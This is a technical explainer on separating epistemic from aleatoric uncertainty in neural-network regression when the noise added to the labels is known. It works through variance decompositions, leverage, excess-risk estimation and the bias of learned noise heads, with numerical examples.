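# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in neural regression when the added noise is known

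## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and why add known noise?

Regression means predicting a number from an input, such as the price of a house from its size and location. A neural network trained for regression ordinarily returns one number, with no indication of how far off it may be. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to supply that indication, and much of its work on neural networks starts by dividing uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) is random variation in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is ignorance of the rule that relates the input to the outcome.

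The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. If a network predicts badly because it saw few examples of a certain kind, the remedy is to collect more of them. If the measurements scatter, more examples of the same quality will not make the next measurement easier to predict, so whoever uses the prediction has to allow for the scatter or find a better instrument. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of clinical machine learning, where a high epistemic estimate marks a case for review.

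### A case where the experimenter knows the noise

Suppose an experimenter chooses a function f and a large set of inputs x, then labels each input y = f(x) + e, where e is a random error drawn anew each time from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Variance, the average squared distance of a random quantity from its mean, is the square of the standard deviation, so this injected noise has variance σ² = 0.01. A network then trains on the pairs of x and y, without ever receiving f(x) and e separately. Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) ran almost exactly this experiment in *DeepUQ*, with a straight line for f, 90,000 training pairs, and 0.1 as the largest of three noise levels.

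Training usually lowers the squared error, (y − prediction)², averaged over the training pairs. At any input, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the labels there. Since e averages to zero, that mean is f(x). A perfect network would return f(x) everywhere and would still miss a typical label by about 0.1.

Real networks also get f(x) wrong. Suppose f(x) = 1.0 at some input, the network predicts 1.1, and the next label is 0.95. The prediction misses the label by 0.15, of which 0.05 is noise and 0.10 is the network's error. Someone who has only the label and the prediction can calculate the total but not the two parts.

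Aleatoric uncertainty here is the spread that would remain in y at a given x even if we knew f and the noise distribution exactly, which is a variance of 0.01. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about f, whether from too little data, a model that cannot represent f, or poor training. Unlike the aleatoric definition, this one doesn't directly give a number, and researchers quantify it in different ways. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with an example. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as about which side a coin will land on, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, and nothing comparable would tell them how the coin will land.

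Writers often call aleatoric uncertainty "data uncertainty" or "irreducible uncertainty", and epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty" or "reducible uncertainty". These short names do not always agree. A shortage of data, for example, produces epistemic uncertainty, although "data uncertainty" means the aleatoric kind. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) uses "model uncertainty" for everything epistemic, whereas Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve it for doubt about which family of functions to fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also concede that "reducible" looks somewhat blurry on closer inspection. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proved that the definition by reducibility and the field's standard epistemic measure can classify the same uncertainty differently.

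Noise is homoscedastic if its size is the same at every input, as in the example above, and heteroscedastic if its size changes with the input. For example, a laser range-finder whose error grows with distance has heteroscedastic noise.

### The total-variance split

Most methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty borrow from Bayesian statistics, which represents ignorance by probabilities. In regression, they start with a prior, the probabilities that a learner gives to candidate functions before seeing any data. The likelihood of a candidate is how probable the observed labels would be if that candidate were the true function. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a label of 1.2 is only mild evidence against a candidate with f(x) = 1.1, which is one standard deviation away, where the bell curve is at 61% of its peak height. It is strong evidence against a candidate with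 f(x) = 0.9, which is three standard deviations away, where the curve is at about 1%. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, the probabilities of the candidates after seeing the data.

If an experimenter measures y n times at a single x, and the learner starts with a flat prior on f(x) and uses no data from neighbouring inputs, the posterior for f(x) is exactly normal, centred on the mean of the n labels, with variance σ²/n. The variance of the next label is σ² + σ²/n, where σ² is the aleatoric part and σ²/n is the epistemic part. With σ² = 0.01, increasing the number of measurements from one to a hundred reduces the epistemic part from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the aleatoric part stays at 0.01.

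For a neural network, each candidate is a setting of the weights, of which there may be millions, and nobody can compute the posterior over these settings exactly. One simple way to approximate it is to train an ensemble of several networks (typically five) separately on the same data, starting from different random weights. Each network serves as one plausible candidate, and the disagreement among them is used to estimate the spread of the posterior. It is not yet clear how accurate this estimate is.

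Suppose that each of M networks returns two numbers at an input. One is a mean prediction μₖ, its estimate of the average label. The other is a noise variance σₖ², its estimate of the scatter around that average, which comes from a second output called a noise head. To combine the networks, imagine picking one of them at random and then drawing a label from the normal distribution with its mean and variance. The variance of a label drawn this way follows from one identity, that a variance equals the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

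- Given network k, the mean of y² is σₖ² + μₖ².
- Averaged over all the networks, the mean of y² is average(σₖ²) + average(μₖ²).
- The overall mean of y is μ̄, the average of the μₖ, so the total variance is average(σₖ²) + [average(μₖ²) − μ̄²].

By the same identity, the bracket is the variance of the μₖ. Hence

total variance = average of the noise variances + variance of the mean predictions.

The law of total variance splits predictive variance into the average noise variance, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

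Suppose three networks predict means of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1, and noise variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.015, at the input where f(x) = 1.0. The average noise variance is 0.015. The means average 1.1, so their variance, the epistemic term, is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0)/3, or about 0.0067. The total is about 0.0217, of which about 69% is attributed to noise. Many statisticians would divide by two instead of three, the usual correction for a small sample. With so few networks, that would raise the epistemic term by half, to 0.01, but the identity holds exactly only when dividing by the number of networks.

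The derivation uses neither f nor σ². The split is arithmetic on the networks' outputs, so it holds exactly even when those outputs are badly wrong.

### How the split reached deep learning

The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are older than deep learning; Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite papers from 1996 and 2009 for them. Kendall and Gal (2017) applied them to networks that process images in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They observed that earlier Bayesian approaches in deep learning had captured one kind of uncertainty or the other, and they wanted a single network to capture both. For tasks such as estimating the depth of every pixel in a photograph, their network returned a prediction and a noise variance per pixel. They estimated the epistemic part with dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. They left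 dropout on at prediction time, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout, so repeated passes through one network give slightly different answers. Kendall and Gal's variance formula is the split derived above, with passes in place of ensemble members.

Kendall and Gal described aleatoric uncertainty as "noise inherent in the observations" and epistemic uncertainty as the kind "which can be explained away given enough data". Young calls the second phrase the most-cited definition in the field. Kendall and Gal argued that very large image collections have already explained away most of the epistemic uncertainty, so it is more useful to model the aleatoric part. They also warned that aleatoric estimates alone cannot identify inputs unlike anything in the training set.

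Later that year, in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017; conference version 2018), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues wrote out the law of total variance and labelled each term. They also gave a version based on entropy, a measure of spread that depends on the whole shape of a distribution. There, the epistemic part is the entropy of the combined forecast minus the average entropy of the forecasts from individual weight settings. This difference equals the mutual information between label and weights, the amount one would expect to learn about the weights by seeing the label.

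They used the split for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the data to collect next. In one test the labels followed y = 7 sin(x) + 3|cos(x/2)|ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the standard deviation of the noise varied from 0 to 3 depending on the input. The 750 training inputs clustered in three places. Epistemic uncertainty rose in the sparse regions between the clusters, where new data would be most informative, but total uncertainty did not identify these regions. After 150 rounds of data collection, networks that chose data by epistemic uncertainty reached a test log-likelihood of −1.79, compared with −1.92 for the same networks using total uncertainty (higher is better). On a second problem, with noise of a different shape, the two strategies performed about equally well.

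### Why researchers inject noise

Depeweg and colleagues could judge their estimates on that first problem because they had written the noise formula themselves. A real dataset usually has one label per input and no record of how much of the label is noise. If a network estimates a noise variance of 0.015 for some house price, there is no true value to compare it with. *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning* (2025), a study of networks for spreadsheet-like data, began with synthetic data for this reason. In one such dataset, where every example's true noise level was known, noise estimates from CatBoost, a decision-tree program, correlated highly with the true values.

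Repeated measurement can get around the problem, because the scatter among measurements of the same thing is noise by construction, but Valdenegro-Toro notes that it requires a special set-up. In the same notes, Valdenegro-Toro denies that epistemic uncertainty has a true value, but Wizgall and colleagues disagree. Without true values, researchers have often tested epistemic estimates by proxy, for instance by checking whether they are higher on inputs unlike the training data. Wizgall and colleagues object that passing such a test does not show that the estimate is correct, and that researchers can start treating the proxy as the definition without noticing.

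Nevin and colleagues give astronomy as an example of a science where physics determines the noise. The number of photons reaching a telescope's detector follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so brighter pixels have more noise in absolute terms. The electronics that read out the detector add a normally distributed error. An astronomer can therefore calculate the correct aleatoric estimate before training a model.

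To imitate such conditions, Nevin and colleagues added noise sometimes to the labels and sometimes to the inputs. Input noise has to be converted into output noise, because the network estimates the noise in its output. On a straight line of slope m, an input error with standard deviation s becomes an output error with standard deviation |m|s. They also used simulated galaxy images of 32 by 32 pixels, with the sum of the pixel values as the label. Independent errors in the 1,024 pixels, each with standard deviation s, add up to an output error of √1024 × s, or 32s, so an output error of 0.1 corresponds to a pixel error of about 0.003.

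An experimenter who chooses the function as well as the noise knows the right answer even where the network has no data. The experiments in *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) used this approach with training sets of 15, 50 and 150 points at two noise levels, and left out every input between −0.5 and 0.5 to see how predictions behaved in the gap. Wizgall and colleagues stayed closer to real data by keeping the inputs of 13 public datasets and replacing the labels with generated ones. Adding noise to the original labels would have been easier, but those labels already contained an unknown amount of noise, so the total would have been unknown too.

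Tests with known added noise are less realistic. Nevin and colleagues caution that their conclusions apply only to their toy datasets, and they chose normally distributed noise because both methods they tested assume it. That makes the test easy, so failing it counts against a method, but a method that passes may still do badly on photographs or patient records.

### What a known noise level leaves open

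In the worked example, the experimenter knows that f(x) = 1.0 and σ² = 0.01, so they can check the three networks' answers. The networks' average prediction was 1.1. Its expected squared error against new labels at that input is 0.02, of which 0.01 comes from the noise and 0.1² = 0.01 from the error in the mean. The ensemble's total variance of 0.0217 is close to this, but its two parts are less accurate. The noise estimate was 0.015 instead of 0.01, and the disagreement was 0.0067, compared with a squared error in the mean of 0.01.

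A model can therefore estimate the total uncertainty well but divide it poorly into epistemic and aleatoric parts. How to divide the error remains an open question even when σ² can be subtracted exactly, because the remainder may reflect scarce data, an unsuitable model or an unlucky training run. It is also unclear whether a noise head can learn the noise variance of 0.01 unaided, since it trains on residuals that combine the noise with the network's own error. This variance is called irreducible because more pairs of x and y would not shrink it, yet the experimenter may well have saved every e and could subtract it from each label.

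## When the noise level is known, what remains to be divided?

If the noise variance σ² is known, subtracting it from the total predictive variance leaves the epistemic part. Some of this remainder still comes from noise, because noise in the training labels causes errors in the fitted function. This share counts as epistemic because more training labels would average it away.

### How label noise gets into the fitted function

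For a neural network nobody can calculate this share exactly, but for a straight line it takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose f is a straight line, and an experimenter fits a line to n noisy labels by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The fitted value at any input x is then a weighted sum of the training labels, f̂(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights

wᵢ = 1/n + (x − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/S,

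where x̄ is the average training input and S is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)². Each label is f(xᵢ) + eᵢ. The weighted sum of the f(xᵢ) is exactly f(x), because least squares recovers a straight line from noise-free points on it. So the error of the fitted line is

f̂(x) − f(x) = Σ wᵢeᵢ.

The eᵢ are independent and each has variance σ², so this sum has variance σ² Σ wᵢ². Statisticians call Σ wᵢ² the leverage of the input, h(x). When the weights are squared and added, the cross terms cancel and

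h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S.

The error in a new label is independent of the errors in the training labels, so the two variances add:

predictive variance = σ² + σ²h(x).

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, part of an online statistics course, derives the same sum.

Take 11 training inputs, 0, 1, ..., 10, with σ = 0.1. Then x̄ = 5 and S = 110.

| Input x | Leverage h(x) | Epistemic variance, σ = 0.1 | Epistemic variance, σ = 0.2 |
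|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.00091 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.0032 | 0.0127 |
| 20 | 2.136 | 0.0214 | 0.0855 |

The noise variance is 0.01 at every input when σ = 0.1, and 0.04 when σ = 0.2. At x = 5, every training label has the same weight in the prediction, 1/11, and the label errors largely cancel. At x = 20, the label at input 10 has weight 0.77 and the label at input 0 has weight −0.59, so small errors in these labels tilt the line, and the resulting prediction error grows with distance from x = 5. About two thirds of the predictive variance at x = 20 is epistemic.

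Doubling σ multiplies every epistemic variance by four. Correct epistemic uncertainty therefore rises with the injected noise, and a method whose epistemic estimate also rises may be working correctly. How much it should rise depends on the amount of data. With 90,000 training pairs, the number Nevin and colleagues used, the average epistemic variance of a least-squares line is only 0.01 × 2/90,000, or about 0.0000002, and even a fourfold rise would be negligible next to the noise.

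A straight-line model has no epistemic variance when the noise is zero, because two noise-free points determine the line. A more flexible model still has epistemic variance between noise-free points.

### What subtracting σ² from the test error gives

Now hold the fitted function fixed and draw fresh labels y = f(x) + e to test it. The squared error is

(f(x) − f̂(x))² + 2e(f(x) − f̂(x)) + e².

The middle term averages to zero because a fresh e is independent of f̂, and e² averages to σ². The expected test error at x is therefore σ² + (f̂(x) − f(x))². *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses the second term, the excess risk, as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over a test set, excess risk is test error minus σ², for any model and training method.

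Subtracting σ² from the training error does not give the excess risk, because a least-squares line partly fits the noise in its own training labels. Its average squared error on the 11 training pairs is expected to be 0.01 × (1 − 2/11) = 0.0082, so subtracting σ² would give a negative value. With fresh labels at the same inputs, the expected error is 0.01 × (1 + 2/11) = 0.0118, and subtracting σ² gives an excess risk of 0.0018.

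Test error varies with the noise drawn for the test labels. If that noise is normal, the average of e² over N labels has a standard deviation of σ²√(2/N), which is about 0.00045 for 1,000 labels. An excess risk of 0.0018 would be clear despite this variation, but one of 0.0002 would be hidden unless the experimenter had kept every e and could remove the noise from each label.

Subtracting σ² is much less useful at a single input. At x = 20 the squared error against one new label averages 0.0314, but it falls below σ² = 0.01 in about 43% of repeated runs of the whole experiment, which makes the difference negative. Averaging over many inputs reduces this scatter but hides how the error varies between inputs. The figure of 0.0018 combines 0.0009 in the middle of the range with 0.0032 at the ends, and it does not measure the error at x = 20, where there were no test labels.

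Even the exact excess risk at one input is a different quantity from σ²h(x). Unless the fitted line happens to be parallel to the true one, the two cross somewhere, and the excess risk is zero at the crossing, although the data justify no more confidence there than nearby. The variance σ²h(x) is the average of the excess risk over all the sets of training noise the experimenter might have drawn. Wizgall and colleagues object to defining epistemic uncertainty as excess risk because a learner cannot tell where its prediction is correct by chance.

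Average excess risk also combines bias with error from label noise, and the two have different remedies. Suppose the true function bends slightly, f(x) = 0.005(x − 5)², and we fit a straight line to the same 11 inputs. Without noise, the best line is flat at 0.05, which is 0.05 too high in the middle of the range and 0.075 too low at the ends. The average squared bias is 0.0020, and label noise adds 0.0018, so the average excess risk is 0.0038. If the true function is straight but the line is fitted to only five labels, the average excess risk is nearly the same, 0.01 × 2/5 = 0.0040.

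Ten times as many labels would cut the 0.0040 to 0.0004, but the 0.0038 only to 0.0021. The difference is far greater outside the training range. At x = 20, the formula σ²h(x) gives 0.0214 for the line fitted to the bent function, while the squared misfit is 1.16.

An experimenter who knows both f and σ² can separate variance from misfit by drawing new training noise many times and refitting each time. The spread of the fits is the variance, and the gap between the average fit and f is the misfit. A scientist who knows only an instrument's error cannot do this, because they have one dataset and do not know f.

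### Classical checks for misfit

Physicists have long had instruments with known errors, and they commonly check fits with the reduced chi-square. Chi-square is the sum of the squared training residuals, with each residual divided by σ before squaring. If the model is linear in its P parameters and correct, chi-square for N labels averages N − P, because each parameter lets the fit absorb some of the noise. The reduced chi-square is chi-square divided by N − P, so it should be near 1. *chi^2 and Linear Fits* gives the example of fitting 8 parameters to 58 data points, for which chi-square should be 50 ± 10. A value of 25 would mean that someone had overestimated the errors. A value far above 50 could mean underestimated errors or a wrong model, but an experimenter who injected the noise can rule out underestimated errors.

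The check is not very sensitive, though. With ten labels at each of the 11 inputs, the straight line fitted to the bent function has an expected reduced chi-square of about 1.20. The statistic's standard deviation is 0.14, so most runs would give no clear sign of the bend. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, calculate that with 1,000 data points the true model's reduced chi-square has a standard deviation of 0.045, so values from 0.865 to 1.135 cannot be used to distinguish between models.

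For neural networks the problem is worse, because nobody knows what to subtract from N. Andrae and colleagues illustrate this with the function A cos(Bx + C), which has only three parameters but can pass through any number of labels at distinct inputs if B is large enough, making chi-square zero whatever the noise. They conclude that for nonlinear models in general, the number of degrees of freedom (which N − P was meant to count) can lie anywhere between 0 and N − 1 and may change during fitting. They advise never using reduced chi-square for such models. *Fitting and Comparing Galactic Foreground Models for Unbiased 21-cm Cosmology* (2023) repeats the warning for models of our galaxy's radio emission and adds that priors on the parameters make the expected value even harder to find. A penalty on large weights, common in training networks, acts as such a prior. Held-out labels remove the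 need to count degrees of freedom. On those labels, the squared errors of the true f divided by σ² average 1 regardless of the number of parameters, so comparing a model's average with 1 is equivalent to the subtraction in the previous section, in different units.

Repeated measurements are more informative. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, splits the residuals in two. Pure error is the scatter of the labels around their own average at each input, and it doesn't depend on any model. Lack of fit is the distance of those averages from the fitted curve. With n labels at m distinct inputs, nᵢ of them at input xᵢ, and p parameters, the two estimates are

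pure error = Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (n − m)

lack of fit = Σᵢ nᵢ(ȳᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² / (m − p).

If the model is right, the mean squares for pure error and lack of fit both estimate σ². For the line fitted to the bent function with ten labels per input, they are 0.010 and 0.034. Their ratio is about 3.4, well above the roughly 2.0 that chance would exceed one time in twenty. The same 110 labels barely moved the reduced chi-square because it spreads the misfit over 108 degrees of freedom, most of which contain only noise, while the lack-of-fit term spreads it over 9.

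A known σ² can replace the pure error. Repeats are still useful because averaging ten labels cuts the noise variance at an input from 0.01 to 0.001, which makes a small misfit easier to detect. Fresh repeats also get around the problem of the single input. The average of 100 new labels at x = 20 would typically lie within 0.01 of f(20), while the line fitted to a straight function typically misses by about 0.15 there, so the squared error at that input is easy to measure. But this is the error of one fitted line, and measuring it doesn't reveal how much is misfit. Repeats also require the same number of new labels at every other input of interest, so they suit simulators and laboratory assays better than house prices.

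### Fixing the noise in the likelihood

So far σ² has served to check a finished model. A Bayesian model can use it during fitting, as the known width of the likelihood. The standard case is a Gaussian process, a prior over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. With K for the matrix of covariances among training inputs, k* for the covariances between a new input and the training inputs, and a prior mean of zero, the posterior at the new input has

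mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

The variance is the epistemic part, and adding σ² gives the variance of a new label. A larger σ² shrinks the subtracted term, so epistemic variance rises with the noise here too.

The labels y appear only in the mean, so once the kernel and σ² are fixed, even a surprising label does not change the epistemic variance. This makes it important to use the right σ².

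Suppose one input has ten labels, the prior variance there is 1, the true noise variance is 0.01, and the user enters s² as the noise variance. The posterior mean is 10/(10 + s²) times the average label, and the posterior variance is s²/(10 + s²).

- Entering 0.01 gives a variance of 0.001, which is correct.
- Entering 0.0001 gives 0.00001, a hundred times too small, although the average of the ten labels still varies by as much as before.
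- Entering 1 gives 0.091 and pulls the mean 9% of the way towards zero. If the true value is 1, the expected squared error is then about 0.009, nine times what it need have been, and the stated variance is ten times larger again.

When the labels lie at different inputs, the wrong setting also changes the shape of the function. If s² is too low, the curve fits the noise in individual labels. If it is too high, the curve flattens real bends, and the model attributes them to noise.

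*Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024) shows how to include a known noise level when training a very wide neural network. Earlier work had shown that such a network, trained by gradient descent until it converges, computes the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with zero noise, and so reproduces every noisy label. The 2024 paper proves that adding a penalty β‖θ − θ₀‖² to the mean squared error, where θ₀ are the starting weights, gives the posterior mean for a noise variance of σ² = Nβ, where N is the number of training examples. If noise of variance 0.01 were added to 1,000 labels, β would be 0.00001. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) describes the same correspondence and notes that the trained weights still depend on the random start, which it handles with a special initialisation.

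Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained additional networks to approximate the posterior variance, and with five they came close to the exact answer on a one-dimensional toy problem. Their proof assumes very wide networks and they report no other experiments, so how well the method works for ordinary networks remains to be shown.

An ensemble can use σ² more directly by adding fresh noise of variance σ² to the labels for each network and training with a suitable penalty on the weights, as in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020). The networks then differ by about as much as networks trained on repeated draws of the original noise. The match is exact for the least-squares line, since refitting to labels with added noise gives lines whose variance at x is σ²h(x).

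If the entered noise variance is wrong, some estimates of the epistemic part are affected less than others. The Laplace approximation sets the posterior's width from the curvature of the loss around the fitted weights. For the straight line this gives s²h(x), so entering s = 0.2 when σ is 0.1 makes every epistemic variance four times too large. The "sandwich" estimate also uses the loss gradients of the individual examples, which contain the actual residuals. For the line, s² cancels and the result is close to σ²h(x). *Ribbon* (Gibson, Tipton and colleagues, 2026) obtains the sandwich form for large models with little compute, by approximating the effect of refitting the model many times with the training examples randomly reweighted. In its regression tests all methods shared a single noise estimate, so only the epistemic parts differed. The sandwich form corrects the scale of the epistemic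 variance but does not correct misfit in the mean.

### Predicting the error and subtracting the noise

Because posterior variance leaves out misfit, Lahlou and colleagues chose to estimate excess risk itself. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), has a main model and a second model that learns how large the first one's errors are:

1. Train the main model.
2. Record its squared error on each example in a held-out set.
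3. Train the second model to predict that error from the input.
4. Subtract the noise variance from the predicted error.

The held-out set is needed, as before, because errors on the training data are too small. Lahlou and colleagues consider several cases for the noise variance. It may be zero, as in a noiseless simulator, or known from the margins of error of laboratory instruments. If the experimenter can measure the same input several times, a model can learn the noise variance from the variance of the repeats. If none of these applies, one subtracts nothing and treats the whole predicted error as a cautious upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

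The DEUP paper illustrates what posterior variance misses with a Gaussian process fitted to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the process's stated uncertainty was much too small to cover the true function. A second Gaussian process, fitted with five further points, was almost certain everywhere. DEUP also trained a separate model on the first process's errors at those five points. This model learned that the first process had been overconfident, and it gave more sensible uncertainty estimates in the gap.

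DEUP needs far more held-out data when the labels are noisy, as Lahlou and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment with added noise. In the line example, the squared errors against new labels at x = 5 average 0.0109, of which only 0.0009 is excess risk, and a single squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.015. Estimating the excess risk to within a third of its value would take roughly 2,600 held-out labels near that input, compared with one label if there were no noise. DEUP therefore works best where excess risk is large compared with σ², which is also where estimating it matters most.

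Lahlou and colleagues also tested the approach on real data from 1,385 pairs of cancer drugs, predicting how well each pair works together. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.47, against 0.30 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.14 for Monte Carlo dropout. The approach's 68% intervals contained only 36% of the test values, though the ensemble's contained 11%. They had no noise estimate to subtract, so these figures are for total uncertainty. The results are evidence that the second model can rank errors, but they don't test whether it can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

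Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, also train a second network on the errors of a frozen first one, but they do not subtract the noise, so its output mixes noise with model error. Their results show a further weakness of learning from errors, since the second network has to be trained on the kind of error it is supposed to predict. They trained it on about 3,000 indoor photographs with known depths, then tested whether its uncertainty was higher for mirrored photographs, a change the main model had not seen. It gave a mirrored image higher uncertainty than an ordinary one 79% of the time, against 97% for an ensemble. Adding distorted images to the second network's training set improved its performance considerably.

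*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) raises a more basic objection to learning epistemic uncertainty from data. Epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data, so it has no true value to learn from, as Valdenegro-Toro also holds. The objection is mainly to networks that output their own epistemic uncertainty. It applies less to DEUP, because every held-out error is an observed number and excess risk has a definite value once the model and f are fixed. But that value changes each time the model is retrained. So when new data keep arriving, Lahlou and colleagues give the second model information about the training set as well as the input, such as how densely the training data cover the region around that input.

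### Which part of a model's variance comes from label noise?

For the least-squares line, all of σ²h(x) comes from label noise, because the same 11 labels always give the same line. A neural network's fitted function also depends on its random starting weights and on which inputs were sampled, so it would vary even without noise. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, calculated how much each source contributes in a simplified network with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained.

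They split the variance into the parts each source explains alone and the parts that sources explain only in combination. Two of the seven parts are zero, including the one for label noise alone, because a given list of random errors, paired with inputs drawn at random, pushes the fitted function in no consistent direction. Label noise contributes to the variance only in combination with the particular inputs.

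| Part of the variance | Effect of σ² | Averaging k networks trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | none | divides it by k |
| Sampled inputs | none | no change |
| Weights and inputs together | none | divides it by k |
| Inputs and label noise together | proportional to σ² | no change |
| Weights, inputs and label noise together | proportional to σ² | divides it by k |

Misfit is separate from all of these, and averaging networks does not change it either. Even an infinitely large ensemble keeps some of the variance due to label noise in its average prediction if its members share one training set. The members' disagreement does not include this variance, since they all share it. In the straight-line example, the members would agree perfectly, so their disagreement at x = 20 would be zero instead of 0.0214. Training each network on its own independently drawn dataset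 would shrink the parts that involve inputs or label noise, but few people have several datasets available.

The interactions can be large. When the hidden layer has about as many units as there are training examples, and there is no penalty on the weights, both interaction terms that involve weights and inputs grow without limit. One of these terms does not involve label noise, so test error would peak even without noise, though noise makes the peak higher. Adlam and Pennington also show that the law of total variance alone is ambiguous, because it attributes the peak to the random start ("optimisation") when applied in one order and to sampling when applied in the other. Their formulas assume a very large network, normally distributed inputs and a linear target, and simulations with about 16,000 training examples agreed with them.

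No such formula exists for trained networks in general. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use a coarser division into variance from the data, which includes label noise, and variance from the training procedure, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They treat misfit separately and divide it into two parts. One part arises because no setting of the weights can represent f, and it disappears for a large enough network. The other arises because finite data and the penalties used in training keep the network from fitting f even when it could represent it. In their example, f oscillates rapidly at small inputs, where the noise is close to zero, and a regularised ensemble misses these oscillations while its members largely agree.

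## What does a network's noise output learn?

Researchers rarely know σ² unless they added the noise themselves, so they usually estimate it with a noise head. Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, showed how to train one from the labels alone, and their loss is still the usual one.

### The loss and its gradients

Write μ for the network's mean prediction at some input and v for the variance that its noise head gives there. If labels at that input follow a normal distribution with this mean and variance, the likelihood of a label y is

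exp(−(y − μ)²/(2v)) / √(2πv).

Making the training labels as probable as possible is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of these likelihoods. Apart from a constant, each label contributes

L = (y − μ)²/(2v) + ½ log v.

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. In the first term, a large v reduces the penalty for a large error. The second term grows with v, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting very large noise everywhere. If v is a fixed constant, the loss reduces to that of ordinary least-squares regression. Nix and Weigend made v the exponential of a weighted sum, which keeps it positive, and gave the noise output some hidden units of its own.

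Training moves each output against its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that output:

slope in μ = (μ − y)/v

slope in v = (v − (y − μ)²)/(2v²).

For a single label, the slope in v is zero when v equals the squared residual (y − μ)². For many labels at one input, with μ held fixed, the slopes cancel when v equals the average squared residual, so that average is the best value of v. The true noise variance appears in neither formula. Nix and Weigend note that their update rule for the noise head is equivalent to training a separate network with the squared errors as targets.

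### Misfit ends up in the noise estimate

In the first worked example, f(x) = 1.0, the mean prediction was 1.1 and σ² was 0.01. The average squared residual over many labels at that input is 0.1² + 0.01 = 0.02, so a noise head trained on those labels learns 0.02, twice the true variance. The average loss is lower at v = 0.02 (−1.46) than at the true variance, v = 0.01 (−1.30), so training moves the head away from the correct value.

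Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, showed that with constant noise and a fixed mean prediction, the expected value of the best v is σ² plus the average squared distance between the predictions and the noise-free function. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the same result for each input separately. The expected estimate at x is the true noise variance there plus the squared distance between the prediction and the noise-free function. They add that this holds whether the mean and the variance train together or one after the other. A better mean prediction shrinks the extra term.

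As early as 1994, Nix and Weigend wrote that their predicted error is the sum of the underlying noise and the model's misspecification. Later authors often treated the same output as a measure of noise alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this problem lasted partly because papers that claimed to separate the two uncertainties usually reported prediction accuracy without comparing the estimated noise with the true noise.

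### Memorised noise goes missing

The opposite error occurs when the mean prediction fits some of the noise in the training labels. The squared residual of a label y = f + e contains the cross term 2e(f − μ), which averages to zero for fresh labels. Zhang and colleagues also drop this term for the training labels, which is correct if μ does not depend on e. But training on a label moves μ towards it, so a positive e tends to raise μ and lower f − μ, which makes the cross term negative on average. Yi and Bessa make the independence assumption explicit by taking their expectation over a fresh label, but they train their variance network on residuals from the same data used to fit the mean.

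The straight line in the previous section, with two parameters and 11 labels, absorbed 2/11 of the noise variance in this way. For least squares with P parameters, N labels and no misfit, the share is P/N, so the expected mean squared training residual is σ²(1 − P/N). If σ² = 0.01 and the model has half as many parameters as labels, this is 0.005. The expected mean squared error on fresh labels at the same inputs is 0.015, so a noise head that learned from the training residuals would output half the true noise variance and a third of that error.

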